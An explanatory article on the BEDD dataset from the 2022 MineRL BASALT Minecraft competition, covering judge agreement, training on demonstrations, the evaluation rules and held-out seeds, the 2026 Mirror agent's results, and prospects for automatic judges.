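Neither the *BEDD* paper nor the 2022 competition report states how often two judges agreed about the same pair of videos. This is a serious gap for tasks that depend on taste. If one judge prefers huge waterfalls and another prefers neat ones, TrueSkill treats their disagreement as random variation in the agents' performance.

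The data may not be able to fill the gap. Seventeen players make 136 possible pairs, and each task had ten seeds according to the competition report, or eleven according to *BEDD*. With one video per player and seed, that makes about 1,400 pairs of videos per task, but an average task has only 762 judgments. Most pairs of videos probably had one judge or none. Because the software favored close matches, some pairs may have been judged more than once, and researchers could use those for a first estimate. A new study would be more reliable and fairly cheap. Having three people judge each of 200 pairs would cost about $2,900 at 2022 rates.

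Both human players scored higher than every listed agent on all four tasks, and Random scored lowest on all four. These results are the clearest evidence that the judgments are sound, because careless or arbitrary judging would be unlikely to produce them. They show that judges could recognise large differences in skill, but the judges may still have disagreed about agents of similar quality.

The organisers collected no demographic information about the judges or the players who recorded the demonstrations, which helped protect the judges' anonymity. The dataset therefore can't show whether age or nationality, for example, explains any disagreement between judges. The task descriptions were only in English, and Milani and colleagues suggest that adding other languages could show how language and culture influence people's judgments.

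## How can BEDD be used, and who has used it?

Milani and colleagues intended BEDD for training agents, testing new agents against the stored videos, and building automatic judges. Competition entrants trained on the demonstrations in 2022, and a group at MIT used the demonstrations and the stored videos in 2026. The judgments have been used less, and there seems to be no published automatic judge trained on them.

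### Training on the demonstrations

BEDD's code is a Python library that includes a worked example of behavioural cloning. VPT is too large to fine-tune easily, so the example trains a separate model on top of it. VPT converts each screen image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and the new model learns to predict the player's action from that list. The code then produces videos of the trained agent to compare with the stored ones.

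Before training, the code removes every frame in which the player did nothing. Inactivity is a problem for behavioural cloning because an agent that stands still sees the same image again and is likely to keep standing still. The filter should also discard most of the footage of players looking at their finished waterfalls.

The example follows voggite, the team that placed third in 2022. According to the competition report by Milani and colleagues, voggite calculated the embeddings for all the demonstrations once and trained a small model on them, so the team could test changes quickly. It gave extra weight to rare actions and wrote rules by hand for actions that mark a new stage of a task. For example, after the agent emptied its bucket to make a waterfall, it was supposed to climb down the mountain and take a picture of the waterfall.

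Such rules made up for a weakness in the fine-tuned VPT agent. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the 2022 tasks, attributes the agent's trouble with waterfalls, pens and houses to its short window of recent images, which was too short for long plans.

GoUp, the winner, used the demonstrations mainly as a source of images. The team noticed that in every task the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does its work there. They labelled almost 26,000 images by hand and trained image-recognition models on them: 10,000 for caves and holes, 10,000 for flat ground, 4,000 for animals and 1,750 for mountain tops. A version of VPT, fine-tuned on the FindCave recordings, moved the agent around, and scripts handled most of the other steps.

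To build a house, GoUp's agent first had to find flat ground. When the detector found some, a script tested it by making a few moves and checking how the image changed. If the ground was uneven, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and if that failed, it went elsewhere. Once it had level ground, it ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, using straight lines in the image to keep itself facing the right way.

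UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations while it played. It encoded its recent images with VPT, found the recorded moment with the most similar embedding, and copied what the person did next. The measure of similarity was the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between two embeddings x and y:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The agent searched again when the distance between its situation and the recorded one passed a threshold, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play). Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) reported in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* that a version of this method performed about as well as trained models. It could also switch to a new task without retraining when given different demonstrations.

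A method that copies recordings directly depends on the quality of the recording it selects. If UniTeam's search had matched one of the 67 episodes in which a player left the cave and kept looking, the agent would have left too.

### Testing a new agent

Milani and colleagues set five rules for comparing a new agent with the stored ones:

- The agent may see only the screen images. Its developers may read other game information while they work on it.
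- Nobody may modify the four environments.
- Researchers may simplify the controls, but must do so for every method they compare.
- They must rate agents with TrueSkill, using the held-out seeds below.
- People must make the final judgments.

| Task | Held-out seeds |
|---|---|
| FindCave | 14169, 65101, 78472, 76379, 39802, 95099, 63686, 49077, 77533, 31703, 73365 |
| MakeWaterfall | 95674, 39036, 70373, 84685, 91255, 56595, 53737, 12095, 86455, 19570, 40250 |
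| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21212, 85236, 14975, 57764, 56029, 65215, 83805, 35884, 27406, 5681265, 20848 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 52216, 29342, 67640, 73169, 86898, 70333, 12658, 99066, 92974, 32150, 78702 |

Random seeds would not work for the animal pen task because the game sometimes starts the player in a snowy village with no animals. The organisers promised entrants that the evaluation worlds would have suitable animals nearby.

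The seeds for the test worlds are public, so only a researcher's honesty prevents an agent from being trained in them. BEDD's rules also don't limit computing power or training data, unlike those of the 2022 competition. The competition's organisers retrained each finalist's agent for up to four days on one NVIDIA Tesla K80, an already old graphics chip, with at most ten hours of human feedback. Entrants could add no more than 30 MB of their own data and models. If a new agent beats GoUp under BEDD's looser rules, it may be because it used more computing power or training data.

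The judging platform is a small web server. Researchers add their agent to the pool, send judges a link and store the answers in a database, from which the code recalculates the ratings. This should be much cheaper than collecting all the comparisons again. Each comparison involves two players, so the 17 stored players took part in about 359 each on average. At the 2022 cost of $4.87 per comparison, 359 comparisons for one new agent would cost about $1,750, compared with $14,849 for the original set.

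### Mirror

The most substantial later use of BEDD is in Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, which came out of MIT in October 2026. Their agent, Mirror, learns what to do by watching people and learns which buttons to press by trying things out. It has two parts:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_{\text{VP}}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{V2A}}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, \hat{o}_{t+1})$$

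The first part, the video planner (VP), takes the images so far, o, and generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next, ô. The second, the video-to-action model (V2A), infers the action, a, that would produce that video. Mirror's V2A model was trained without any recorded key presses, unlike the similar model OpenAI had used to label web videos for VPT, which was trained on nearly 2,000 hours of them.

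It learns in a loop. The planner generates the next moments of play, the V2A model predicts the actions, and the agent carries them out with some random variation. Training then uses what happened, not the plan. If the plan shows a block breaking but the agent only walks into it, the model still learns what walking forward looks like.

The random variation keeps the agent from getting stuck. While the block is intact, the planner keeps proposing that it should break, and eventually the agent happens to hold down the right button. The model then has its first example of mining and can mine deliberately next time.

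To build the planner, Ryu and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter video model from NVIDIA on 2,916 hours of OpenAI's VPT recordings, which took about 4,700 hours of computing on NVIDIA H200 chips. They then fine-tuned a copy for each BASALT task on BEDD's human videos of that task, without the actions. When generating plans, they also amplified the difference between the fine-tuned planner and a less specialised one, which kept the agent on its task.

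Players stop by pressing ESC, which leaves no trace in the video, so Ryu and colleagues trained the planner to predict a grey screen at the point where the player had pressed the key. The planner's training therefore used a little information about the players' actions, although the V2A model never received it.

Mirror achieved the success rates below after five hours of gameplay, or 360,000 steps. VIPER is another method that learns from video without action labels. STEVE-1, GROOT, OpenHA and JARVIS-VLA are earlier Minecraft agents that Ryu and colleagues class as vision-language-action models. KAIROS is a 2022 competition entry.

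| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, V2A trained on human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, no action labels | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1, GROOT and OpenHA (each) | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
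| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning from VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ryu and colleagues took the 2022 agents' episodes directly from BEDD and tested on its 11 seeds. They don't give the number of attempts, but every agent's success rate is a multiple of one eleventh, so each agent probably had one attempt per seed. The human success rate of 95% would fit 21 successes in 22 attempts, if it includes both of BEDD's human players.

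With 11 attempts, the success rates are imprecise. Mirror's 82% would be 9 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 95%, and UniTeam's 64% would be 7, two fewer. Training the V2A model on human actions added one success on each of the two easier tasks, which could easily be chance. A score of 0 out of 11 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Luck is a poor explanation for the waterfall result, even though Mirror apparently succeeded only four times. The eight other learned agents in the table never succeeded in what would be 88 attempts.

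According to the paper's abstract, Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered task knowledge, but GoUp equalled it on waterfalls and beat it on pens and houses. Averaged over the four tasks, GoUp succeeded 45% of the time and Mirror 30%. Mirror's advantage is that it needed no hand-written scripts. GoUp's scripts were also brittle. Its agent could pour the water and then freeze once underwater, while Mirror swam out.

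None of the learned agents built a pen or a house. Limited time may partly explain the failure on houses, since people took six and a half minutes on average to build one and Ryu and colleagues ran their planner for only about five. They also didn't test general-purpose AI models on these tasks, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 could do.

It is hard to say how much of Mirror's success is due to BEDD. The planner had already seen eight times as much footage from VPT. In a separate test, Mirror entered a cave in 5 of 10 attempts with only a text prompt and no fine-tuning for the task, though this was easier than FindCave because the world was designed to have a cave. Ryu and colleagues don't report a BASALT test without the fine-tuning, which would have shown how much BEDD contributed.

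### What counts as success

Ryu and colleagues replaced human comparisons with what they call objective criteria, so Mirror's results are not BASALT ratings. An agent passed FindCave by entering a cave or ravine, whether or not it stopped there. For MakeWaterfall, it had to place the water and have the waterfall in view when the episode ended, which counted as taking the picture even if time had run out. The appendix gives no criteria for the other two tasks and doesn't identify who checked the videos.

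For finding caves, this shortcut seems to work. The criteria give the same ranking as BEDD's judges, with UniTeam first, GoUp second, and KAIROS and behavioural cloning behind them. For building houses, GoUp looks nearly human by the criteria, succeeding 91% of the time against 100% for people, but BEDD's judges gave it 1.11 and the two people 2.28 and 2.34. The judges were comparing location, materials, style and looks, and a recognisable house can fail on all of these.

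The waterfall figures differ for a similar reason. In BEDD's judgments, GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as humans did, but its success rate fell to 36% when the waterfall also had to be in the final image. Neither criterion measures the fuzzy part of the task, which is whether the waterfall was beautiful.

### Automatic judges

Milani and colleagues hoped that researchers would train models on BEDD's comparisons to predict which of two attempts people would prefer. Developers could then get quick feedback while building an agent and save human judges for the final test. They also hoped that the detailed answers and written reasons would show which qualities matter most to people. In 2024 they presented BEDD again at a workshop of ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and described it as a resource for multi-modal AI systems, which handle more than one kind of data, such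 as video and text.

Two teams in the 2022 competition worked on reward models before BEDD's judgments existed. KAIROS showed people pairs of videos of its own agent during training, fitted a reward model to their choices, and trained the agent on both that reward and the demonstrations. KABasalt attempted something similar and spent much of its effort on making VPT work with standard reinforcement learning software. Both won research prizes for following the spirit of the competition, but scored slightly below the organisers' baseline, at −0.36 and −0.38 against −0.32.

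The Evaluation Dataset's small size may have discouraged others. Excluding draws, it has 1,914 overall verdicts, or 411 to 521 per task. These cover 17 players in 11 worlds, so each task has at most about 190 different videos. A model could do well on them by learning to recognise the two human players, whose videos usually won, without learning what makes a good house.

Researchers have also used general-purpose models as judges without training them on human comparisons. *MineLand* (2024), a Minecraft simulator for large groups of agents, used a GPT-4 model to score buildings from 1 to 5, given pictures of the blueprint and the result. BuildVillageHouse has no blueprint, so a judge of that task would have to infer the village's style.

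A picture of the result is also not enough to judge an agent that can do damage along the way. *ViSTa Dataset* (Lindner, 2024) tested whether vision-language models could judge tasks that depend on the order of events, using more than 4,000 videos from Minecraft, a virtual home and the real world. The models recognised objects well, but only GPT-4o showed more than a trivial ability to follow a sequence of steps. Newer models may do much better. BEDD's judgments would be a good test of this, since a researcher could check how often a model prefers the same video as the human judge, without training the model.

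### Citations and similar datasets

The University of Bath's undated page for the BEDD paper, by Milani and colleagues, shows only three citations, and a citation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used the data. For example, PLAICraft, a Minecraft project from 2025, cites BEDD but doesn't use it. Some uses may have gone uncounted, because researchers can download the BASALT recordings from OpenAI and credit only the competition.

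Not every project that uses OpenAI's Minecraft recordings uses BEDD. Most of those recordings belong to VPT, whose contractors often played with no set goal. *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model* (2024) trained on 4.7 million Minecraft frames, mostly or entirely from VPT, and used GPT-4V to write the missing instructions. BEDD has more than five times that many frames, and the player's goal is known in all of them, but it covers only four goals. The VPT recordings are therefore the more natural choice for a model that should follow many different instructions.

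### An ageing leaderboard

The stored agents date from 2022, which limits how precisely BEDD can rate a much better agent. No stored player falls between GoUp and the human players, so an agent halfway between them would beat nearly all the stored agents and lose nearly every match against the humans. Its exact position would be hard to determine from those results.

Researchers can add newer agents to the platform, but Milani and colleagues said in 2023 that they did not intend to add data themselves. Unless researchers publish their own videos and judgments, each new agent will be compared only with the 2022 agents. Mirror would be a useful addition, at least for the cave and waterfall tasks, because its success rates on them matched or exceeded those of every 2022 agent.

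Milani and colleagues also warn that researchers may overfit to the four tasks, so that scores rise without agents getting better at fuzzy tasks in general. For example, the detectors and building scripts in GoUp's agent would be little help with a bridge or a garden. To address this, Milani and colleagues propose developing more tasks without programmed rewards, in Minecraft and elsewhere.
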